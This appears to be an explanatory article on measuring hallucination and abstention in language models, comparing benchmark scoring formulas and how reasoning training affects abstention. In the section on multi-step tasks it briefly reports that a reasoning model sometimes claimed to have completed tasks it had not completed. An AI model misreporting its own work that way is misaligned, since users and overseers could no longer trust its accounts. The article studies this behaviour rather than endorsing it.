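# Hallucination, abstention and accuracy in reasoning models, and how errors build up in multi-step tasks

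## What do accuracy, hallucination rate and abstention rate measure?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a wrong birthday or a description of a function that a software library does not have. When asked a factual question, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly (hallucinate), or abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer, for example by replying "I don't know" or asking for missing information. Researchers combine counts of these outcomes into several measures, which often rank the same models differently. Two published figures that are both called "hallucination rate" may not be comparable.

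### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a reply, it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model to predict the next word well across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucination partly to pretraining, because the statements in that text aren't labeled true or false.

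A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. It may try one approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers usually get this behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the highly rated ones more probable. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the GPT-5 models.

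In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check rates each attempt. A program compares the model's final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. With a plain pass-or-fail check, only attempts that pass earn a reward, so "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer. No person has to read the attempts, so developers can run very large numbers of them, but only on tasks for which a check exists.

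### False to a document, false about the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how far researchers differ over the word "hallucination". A user supplies a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might call it correct.

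In the older usage, a hallucination is output that doesn't match a source document. The term first appeared in work on machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence, and then spread to summarisation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a company missed analysts' expectations according to an article, but exceeded them according to the model's summary. In the newer usage, a hallucination is output that is false about the world. For example, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami, when the winner was Jon Fosse. The model has no source document in this case and relies only on what it retained from training.

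Liu and colleagues bring both usages under one definition. The evaluator specifies a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. A response contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference. If the reference is not enough to determine whether a claim is true, the claim counts as unknown rather than false.

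Papers also differ in how they use the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In the usage that Liu and colleagues describe as standard, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, while an extrinsic one goes beyond what the source can confirm and may well be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies "extrinsic" to statements that contradict the training data or external reality. The same true sentence could therefore count as an extrinsic hallucination under the first definition but not as a hallucination under the second. The discussion below mostly concerns false statements about the world, which is what "hallucination" means here unless qualified.

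### SimpleQA and the three outcomes

In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), paid annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team kept only questions where the two answers matched. A third annotator then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions. From the disagreements, the team estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty, mostly because a question is ambiguous or reputable sources conflict.

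While writing SimpleQA's questions, annotators looked at four responses from OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. Because the questions were selected for model errors, a model's error rate on SimpleQA is not its error rate on everyday questions.

A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate the boundaries between these grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer despite the hedge. A response that leaves out the answer without contradicting it counts as not attempted, even if it doesn't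 include the words "I don't know". The grader seems dependable enough, since the team read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

In its 2025 note, OpenAI compares two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA without web search. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Both models are now old, and by March 2026 the latest reasoning model in the GPT-5 series was GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). The comparison is still useful because the two models have similar accuracy but very different error and abstention rates.

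### What the measures make of the same answers

A model answers *c* percent of questions correctly, answers *w* percent wrongly and abstains on *a* percent, so *c* + *w* + *a* = 100. Every commonly used measure is calculated from these percentages.

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* | 24% | 22% |
| Abstention rate | *a* | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong-answer share | *w* | 75% | 26% |
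| Hallucination rate | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 75/76, about 99% | 26/78, about 33% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | 24/99, about 24% | 22/48, about 46% |
| Net score | *c* − *w* | −51 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly better on accuracy but much worse on wrong-answer share, hallucination rate, accuracy on attempted questions and net score. The abstention rate alone doesn't rank the models, because whether abstaining is good or bad depends on what the model would otherwise have answered. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the two models were almost the same, and would miss that the newer one gave about a third as many wrong answers.

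Accuracy on attempted questions is the chance that an answer the model gives is right, which is what a person reading the answer wants to know. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. This rate is easy to misread. A model that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstained.

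A model can give fewer wrong answers and have a lower hallucination rate than another, yet be a worse source of facts. In the SimpleQA results of the GPT-5 System Card, the very small gpt-5-thinking-nano got 11% of questions right, got 31% wrong and abstained on 58%, while the full-size gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. The small model's hallucination rate is about 35%, against 89% for the larger one. But when the small model does answer, it is wrong nearly three times in four, and its net score (right minus wrong) is −20, against +15 for the larger model.

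Net score puts right and wrong answers on one scale, which requires an assumption about how bad a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues suggest a general form in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*p*. Setting *p* to 0 gives accuracy, and setting it to 1 gives net score. For the two models in the table, the totals 24 − 75*p* and 22 − 26*p* are equal when *p* is 2/49, or about 0.04. So o4-mini is the better choice only for users who think a wrong answer does less than about one twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Probably few users think this. At *p* = 9, a penalty that might suit medical or legal work, a model needs at least 90% of its attempts right to avoid a negative score. Both models would then score far below a model that abstained from every question, which would score 0.

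That zero is an oddity of net scores in general. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a 6,000-question test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with net score as the headline figure. They point out that a model that declined every question would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested. Every real model attempted at least 42% of the questions, but a net score near zero can belong to a cautious model or to one that is right and wrong equally often, and readers need the three shares to tell which.

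SimpleQA's summary figure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. It penalises guessing less than net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, at 38.4 against 35.0, but Claude has the higher net score, at −7.2 against −22.6.

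### How much depends on the instructions

The abstention rate depends partly on the model, but also heavily on the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, retested the same two models on SimpleQA, calling the newer one GPT-5-mini. Given only the questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and left 2.6% unanswered. These figures differ by several points from OpenAI's earlier ones, but the pattern is the same. The researchers then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5%, its wrong answers rose to 76.7%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, now ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

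This second run shows that the newer model had slightly lower accuracy in the original comparison because it withheld guesses, not because it had lost knowledge. A few of those guesses would have been right, and accuracy counts a withheld guess as a failure. Most would have been wrong, since adding the instruction to the questions produced about 6 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones.

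Other models vary even more on bare questions. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that Google assembled. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page records that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that they were playing a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%. That is sensible for comparing how much models know, but the new scores give almost no information about whether a model abstains when it should. Jackson and colleagues instead instruct models taking AA-Omniscience to answer only if confident.

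### One name, several denominators

The table's hallucination rate follows Jackson and colleagues, who divide wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. These include wrong answers, abstentions and answers their grader marks "partially correct" because they are right but too coarse. In the GPT-5 System Card, the "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA is wrong answers divided by all questions, which is the wrong-answer share. For the same answers, switching from the System Card's formula to the table's raises the rate from 75% to 99% for o4-mini and from 40% to 89% for the more accurate gpt-5-thinking.

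The same document measures errors in longer replies in two other ways. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the percentage of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for the earlier model o3, and the percentage of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. Rates per claim tend to look small because a long reply contains many easy claims. In OpenAI's tests of seven models without web access, the rates per claim ran from 0.8% to 37.7% across three sets of prompts, while the same models gave wrong answers to between 26% and 75% of SimpleQA questions. Some of that difference comes from counting claims instead of questions and some from SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

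### From single answers to multi-step tasks

All these measures treat each question separately. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. In a multi-step task, the agent takes a sequence of these actions, and later steps rely on the results of earlier ones.

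A wrong answer in a single reply causes harm only once, and the reader has a chance to check it. In a multi-step task, the next reader is usually the model itself. If a coding agent invents the name of a setting in step 3 and writes the next ten files around it, all ten may be useless, and the person who set the task sees only the end product. If the agent had said "I don't know" at step 3, it would only have had to pause and perhaps ask the user a question. An agent may also make false statements about its own work, which can't be checked in an encyclopedia. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 System Card that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it had not completed.

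## Do models that know more also make up less?

In tests, the models that know the most usually aren't the ones that give the fewest false answers. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ more than twentyfold in how many questions they answer wrongly, and in some comparisons the model that knows more also makes up more. Knowing more does limit how many errors a model can make, since one that answers 68% of questions correctly can't get more than 32% wrong. How many of the remaining questions it gets wrong depends on whether it guesses or abstains when it doesn't know.

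Most of the evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis test that ranks models by net score.

### How AA-Omniscience works

At its launch in November 2025, AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose domains where people increasingly use language models and the work depends on precise facts. Together these domains account for 44% of US wages.

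People wrote the questions in SimpleQA, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did most of the question writing for AA-Omniscience. The agent took facts from official documentation and other recognised sources and turned them into questions with short, exact answers. It then rewrote questions that were ambiguous or that made sense only with the source at hand. For example, it changed a question asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Questions that couldn't be fixed were removed, such as one asking when the Python 3.13 documentation had last changed. The team also tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult.

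As with SimpleQA, a second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. The grading is strict about version numbers and legal sections. A model that answers "1.5" when the reference is NumPy version 1.5.0 gets the same grade as one that invents a version. The grading is more lenient about hedges. A model that says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then adds that it could have been one of two philosophers, counts as not having attempted the question.

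In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced this set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Scores within the first version are not fully comparable either, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grading model in August from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna, which raised scores slightly.

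### The same score from opposite habits

The table gives results on version 1.1 as of early November 2026. The fourth column covers abstentions and the few partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.5% | 17.4% | 17.1% | 50.3% | 48.1 |
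| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 22.1% | 9.5% | 70.0% | 46.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 2.2% | 49.5% | 4.3% | 46.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 19.1% | 19.3% | 49.8% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 45.2% | 51.6% | 3.2% | 94.1% | −6.4 |

Some of these figures are better sourced than others. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists the top three models on each measure, in whole numbers. It confirms the net scores of Carbon (54), Opus 5.5 (48) and Fable 5.1 (46), Fable's accuracy (68%), and the hallucination rates of Argon (4%) and Carbon (11%). Carbon's other figures can be calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. The decimals, Argon's accuracy and all the figures for Astra and DeepSeek come from a compilation by Suprmind, a vendor. The compilation is a weaker source, though it agrees with Artificial Analysis wherever the two overlap.

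Argon and DeepSeek have similar accuracy, 48% and 45%, but Argon answers about 2% of all questions wrongly and DeepSeek about 52%. The gap in wrong answers is almost entirely because Argon declines nearly all the questions it can't answer, while DeepSeek almost always gives an answer anyway.

Fable and Argon are effectively tied on net score, at 46.3 and 46.1, because a different sample of 3,000 questions could shift either score by a point or more. But out of every 100 questions, Fable answers 20 more correctly than Argon and 20 more wrongly, and these differences cancel in the net score. When they give a definite answer, Fable is right about 75% of the time and Argon about 96%, but Argon leaves the user without a full answer to half the questions.

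Accuracy probably understates what Argon knows, because some of the guesses it withholds would have been right, as with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. These results don't show how many.

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also carry the label "Default Fallback", which indicates that another model may have supplied some of their answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the arrangement in June, when it tested the earlier Fable 5. When Anthropic's safety checks flag a message, its software can pass the message to a different model, which was then Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of tasks across the ten tests in its overall index, mostly on science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. It counted the substitute's answers, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the result was therefore a blend of two models. Vals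 AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. AA-Omniscience counts a refusal as not attempted, so leaving the fallback out would probably lower the number of both correct and wrong answers.

### What a wrong answer costs

Fable and Argon tie only because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. With a different penalty, the same responses would put one model ahead.

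| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 68.4 | 48.3 | about 59 |
| 1 point | 46.3 | 46.1 | 54 |
| 3 points | 2.0 | 41.6 | about 45 |

If there is no penalty for errors, Fable wins easily. That scoring might suit someone collecting ideas to check later. With a penalty of three points per error, Fable's 22 wrong answers per hundred questions cancel almost all the points from its correct answers, while Argon loses less than seven points.

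Carbon does well in every row. It beats Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a little over half a point, and Argon overtakes it only when the penalty reaches four or five points. The trade-off between knowing a lot and making up little therefore varies between models. Carbon's accuracy is about ten percentage points higher than Argon's, yet it gives only two or three more wrong answers per hundred questions.

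Jackson and colleagues mention halving the penalty as a possible change to their score. On the November results, this would return Fable to first place with a score of about 57, against 56 for Carbon and 47 for Argon. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which is a judgement about harm that measurement cannot settle.

The calculation makes two assumptions that users may not share. The first is that abstaining deserves no penalty, although someone then has to find the answer elsewhere. If each unanswered or partly answered question lost a fifth of a point, the tie at an error penalty of one point would become a 44 to 36 win for Fable. The second is that the responses would stay the same if the penalty changed. The AA-Omniscience instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. Fable might well abstain more if it were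 told that the penalty for an error was three points, so its score of 2.0 does not predict how it would do under different instructions.

### A rising hallucination rate without new falsehoods

Fable has the highest accuracy in the table and the second-highest hallucination rate, 70%. This is partly because the rate's denominator is the number of responses that were not correct, which shrinks as a model learns more.

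Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it got wrong or declined, is 30 out of 60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10, so the rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%. The model gives no new wrong answers, and its net score (right minus wrong) rises from 10 to 30, but anyone who follows only the hallucination rate would think it had become much less honest.

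If the model had instead learned 20 of the answers it used to get wrong, it would have 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 declined, and the rate would have fallen to 25%. So the rate depends on which gaps the new knowledge fills. A model that abstains well declines the questions it recognises as hard, and its wrong answers are ones it gives without any sign of doubt. Ordinary learning might fill the gaps the model recognises more easily than the ones it doesn't, though these results don't test that.

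This model now makes up an answer to 75% of the questions it can't answer, so a user who asks mostly about obscure topics will often get made-up answers. For a user with a typical mix of questions, the wrong-answer share is a more useful measure, and it stayed at 30%.

The choice between these measures affects published rankings. Artificial Analysis ranks models overall by its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to its methodology, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate for another 5%, while the net score isn't used. Argon therefore earns 9.6 of the 15 available points and Fable 8.3, although their net scores are equal.

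### Newer models from the same company

On the first version of AA-Omniscience, some new releases in a model series did not bring both higher accuracy and fewer wrong answers. Each release should bring both if learning more makes models invent less.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro entered the test in first place in late 2025 with a net score of 13, when only four of 40 models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points higher than that of the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54% but a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining questions, or about 40% of all questions.

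Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no more accurate. In March 2026 the live results of Jackson and colleagues' test put the new model's accuracy at 55% and the old one's at 56%. But a month later the new model's net score was 33, which means that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly, a drop of nearly half from the old model.

Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a real example of how the arithmetic of the hallucination rate works. It was about ten points more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro and had about the same share of wrong answers, 22%, yet its hallucination rate was 64%, against roughly 49% for the Gemini model. The grading model changed between the two measurements, which could explain a small difference but not a gap of 15 points.

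The step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 went the other way from Google's. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%, with no change in the net score. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%, which exactly offsets the gain in accuracy. If that share had stayed at 22.0%, the hallucination rate would still have risen to about 67%, because its denominator, the questions not answered correctly, shrank. So roughly 3.5 points of the nine-point rise come from the smaller denominator and the other 5.5 from extra wrong answers. Fable 5.1 became somewhat more likely to guess, but by much less than the headline rate suggests.

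xAI's models moved in yet another direction. Grok 4 had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 64% when the test launched, so about 39% of its answers were wrong. In April 2026 a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 17%. Jackson and colleagues' live results put its net score no higher than 20, and with a hallucination rate of 17% this is possible only if its accuracy was below about 33%. The newer model therefore gave fewer correct answers than Grok 4 and less than half as many wrong ones. Lower accuracy may partly reflect held-back guesses here too.

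That same month, which model ranked best depended on the measure. Google led on net score, OpenAI on accuracy (GPT-5.5, at 57%), and xAI on hallucination rate.

### Model size and general ability

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more parameters can hold more facts. Companies often keep their models' parameter counts secret, so Jackson and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall, and size alone was a poor guide to net score. Two NVIDIA models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than models of similar or larger size. Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B also had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2 that were larger still, because its hallucination rate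 of 51% was one of the lower rates at the time.

In a similar comparison, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting knew more than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but also made up more. GPT-5 got 39% of questions right and Haiku only 16%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, against 26% for Haiku, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Their net scores were roughly −10 and −6.

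A model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines most questions. Late in the first version's use, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can hold few of the facts in the test, so it must have declined nearly every question. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score at the time, 44.

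General ability is not much better than size at predicting how much a model makes up. Jackson and colleagues compared their results with the Intelligence Index, which then covered mostly reasoning, coding and mathematics. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranked high on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so much. Llama 3.1 405B was by then well behind the best models on most tests, yet it did better on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking or Grok 4 Fast, both of which were more capable in general.

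Reliability also varied by subject, which a single figure for how much a model makes up can't show. At launch, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

These comparisons suggest that a model's knowledge and its tendency to abstain are largely separate. Knowledge increases with more parameters and more training text. The tendency to abstain seems to depend on how developers train a model to respond when it is unsure, and companies have evidently made different choices about that. The evidence is correlational, because models from different companies differ in many ways at once and nobody outside those companies can change one factor while holding the rest constant.

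### Limits of the dataset

GPT-5 generated, filtered and revised the original questions, so their wording may suit models from the GPT-5 family. Jackson and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest using several models in future. At launch, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy with Grok 4, which isn't an OpenAI model. That doesn't settle whether the wording helped GPT-5, because nobody knows how it would have done on questions it hadn't written.

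Automated writing can also produce wrong reference answers, and version 1.1 corrected some questions. A wrong reference answer causes a correct answer to be marked wrong but doesn't affect a model that abstains, so it makes confident models look worse than they are. Argon was marked wrong on only about 4% of the questions it answered outright, and some of those must be real mistakes. Unless it had learned the same errors from the same sources, no more than about 4% of the reference answers to those questions can be wrong. This limit doesn't cover the half of the set that Argon didn't answer, which probably contains the more obscure questions.

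Artificial Analysis keeps most questions private so that developers can't train on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 are almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and the average difference is 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the public sample is representative. But Artificial Analysis made the comparison at launch, before developers had much time to train on the public questions, so it can't yet show whether they do.

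The questions are all in English, with many of the sources from English-speaking countries. Like SimpleQA's, they are also much harder than everyday ones.

The most important limit of AA-Omniscience is probably its ban on tools. Many people now use models that can search the web, so a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. Jackson and colleagues expect models like Claude Haiku 4.5, which know little but abstain often, to be useful in such systems. By the same reasoning, Argon's abstentions would do less harm if it could search, while Fable might guess confidently and never search. But knowledge still matters when a model has tools. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a user asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence"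 and find pages about something else. AA-Omniscience can't show which of these two effects is larger.

### Why summarisation tests rank models differently

Some well-known hallucination rankings use an older sense of the word, in which a model hallucinates when it makes a claim that the document it was given doesn't support. Vectara, which sells search software, asks each model to summarize a document and counts how often the summary contains such a claim.

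Such a test requires almost no stored knowledge, so a large model has little advantage. It may even do worse, because a true fact it adds from memory counts as an error if the document doesn't mention it. Models also rarely need to abstain, since the document always contains the material for a good summary. A small model that stays close to the source's wording can therefore rank near the top, yet it might still make up half its answers to questions asked without a document.

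Professional work requires both abilities, because a model has to use supplied documents and its own knowledge at once. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal tasks from the company Harvey in which judges check each finished document against the source files. A document that meets every other requirement but contains one material hallucination gets no credit.

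## Does reasoning make models hallucinate more?

Training a model to reason often makes it answer questions it should decline, especially questions that have no answer. The thinking a trained model does before each reply has a smaller and less consistent effect, increasing false answers on some tests and reducing them on others.

### The o3 result

Much of the research on this question goes back to a result OpenAI published in April 2025, when it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that draws on publicly available facts.

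| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (OpenAI's figure) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI describes its hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. The SimpleQA figures are consistent with this being the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. If OpenAI calculated the PersonQA rate the same way, the last column is roughly the share of questions each model declined to answer.

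On that reading, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions than o1, so it answered 29 more in total. The net score fell from 31 for o1 to 26 for o3. Under Artificial Analysis' formula, the hallucination rate would change much more, rising from 30% to 80%.

OpenAI attributes o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. It attributes o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and so more accurate claims as well as more false ones, but adds that the cause needs more research. On a test of separate questions, making more claims largely means declining fewer questions. OpenAI therefore describes what changed between o1 and o3 but doesn't explain why o3 was so much readier to answer.

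Reasoning alone can't be the reason, because o1 is a reasoning model too. So is gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half of the SimpleQA questions.

A reasoning model might hallucinate more because thinking before it answers makes it more likely to guess, because its training rewarded any answer over none, or because its replies are longer and contain more claims that can be wrong. Most comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones don't separate these causes. Switching thinking on and off in one trained model comes closest to isolating the effect of thinking. Changing which replies earn a reward in training isolates the effect of the reward, and counting errors per claim removes most of the effect of length.

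### Questions that have no answer

The broadest comparison comes from a team at Meta. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept those in which abstaining is sometimes the right response, and added three of their own. The questions that call for abstention are of six kinds:

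- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training data ends
- questions whose answer depends on personal opinion or experience
- problems that leave out a key fact
- requests that leave it unclear what the user wants

For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose prescription is 5 mg per kg, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For the three new datasets, the team took standard mathematics and science questions and deleted everything before the final question, so the model lacked the information it needed.

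A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. The team defined abstention broadly, so a reply that pointed out the missing information or answered only part of the question could count. The judge was right 88% of the time on a hand-labeled sample. The main measure was abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall.

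The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training focuses on, although s1.1 correctly answered more of the answerable questions in those subjects than Qwen did. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts and then solved the resulting problem.

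The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when Kirichenko and colleagues gave it the models' written thinking as well as their answers, but the models still finished with a definite answer. So at least some of the time, the models had detected a problem and answered anyway.

These tests probably make reasoning look worse than it would to a typical user. When a question has no answer, any attempt to answer it is wrong, so a model that answers more readily can only score worse. On PersonQA, the same readiness led o3 to answer 12 more questions per hundred correctly. The comparison also includes only two pairs, both built on models from 2024.

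Models regained some of the lost abstention when Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message) describing when not to answer. Both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more, with little increase in needless abstention. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. But if instructions can restore part of the behaviour, the model still had the ability for that part and was not using it by default.

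### What the reward teaches

The paired models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so the 24% fall could come from either. Kirichenko and colleagues got closer to the cause with Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model first learns to imitate example replies, then learns to favour the kinds of replies that people or other raters prefer. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

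The first two stages improved abstention for most kinds of question, but abstention on problems with a missing fact dropped sharply during the imitation stage, perhaps because the examples included few such problems. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, then reduced abstention. Each stage starts with the model from the stage before, so reinforcement learning must have caused this later drop. The team found consistent results in a larger Tülu model. Their explanation is that rewarding clear-cut correctness also changes how the model handles questions that aren't clear-cut.

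Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained four small open models (1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

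Despite the instruction, the models nearly stopped refusing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues tested all four models on three sets of unanswerable questions, and in nine of the twelve tests the trained model refused 2% or less. But even before training, these models answered most of the questions they should have declined.

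One of their examples shows how a model reaches a false answer. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The original problem specified that the integers start at 1, but the team removed that detail, so many answers are possible. The trained model assumed without any basis that there were 18 integers, did the algebra correctly from there and answered 37. Someone checking only the calculation would find the mistake hard to spot.

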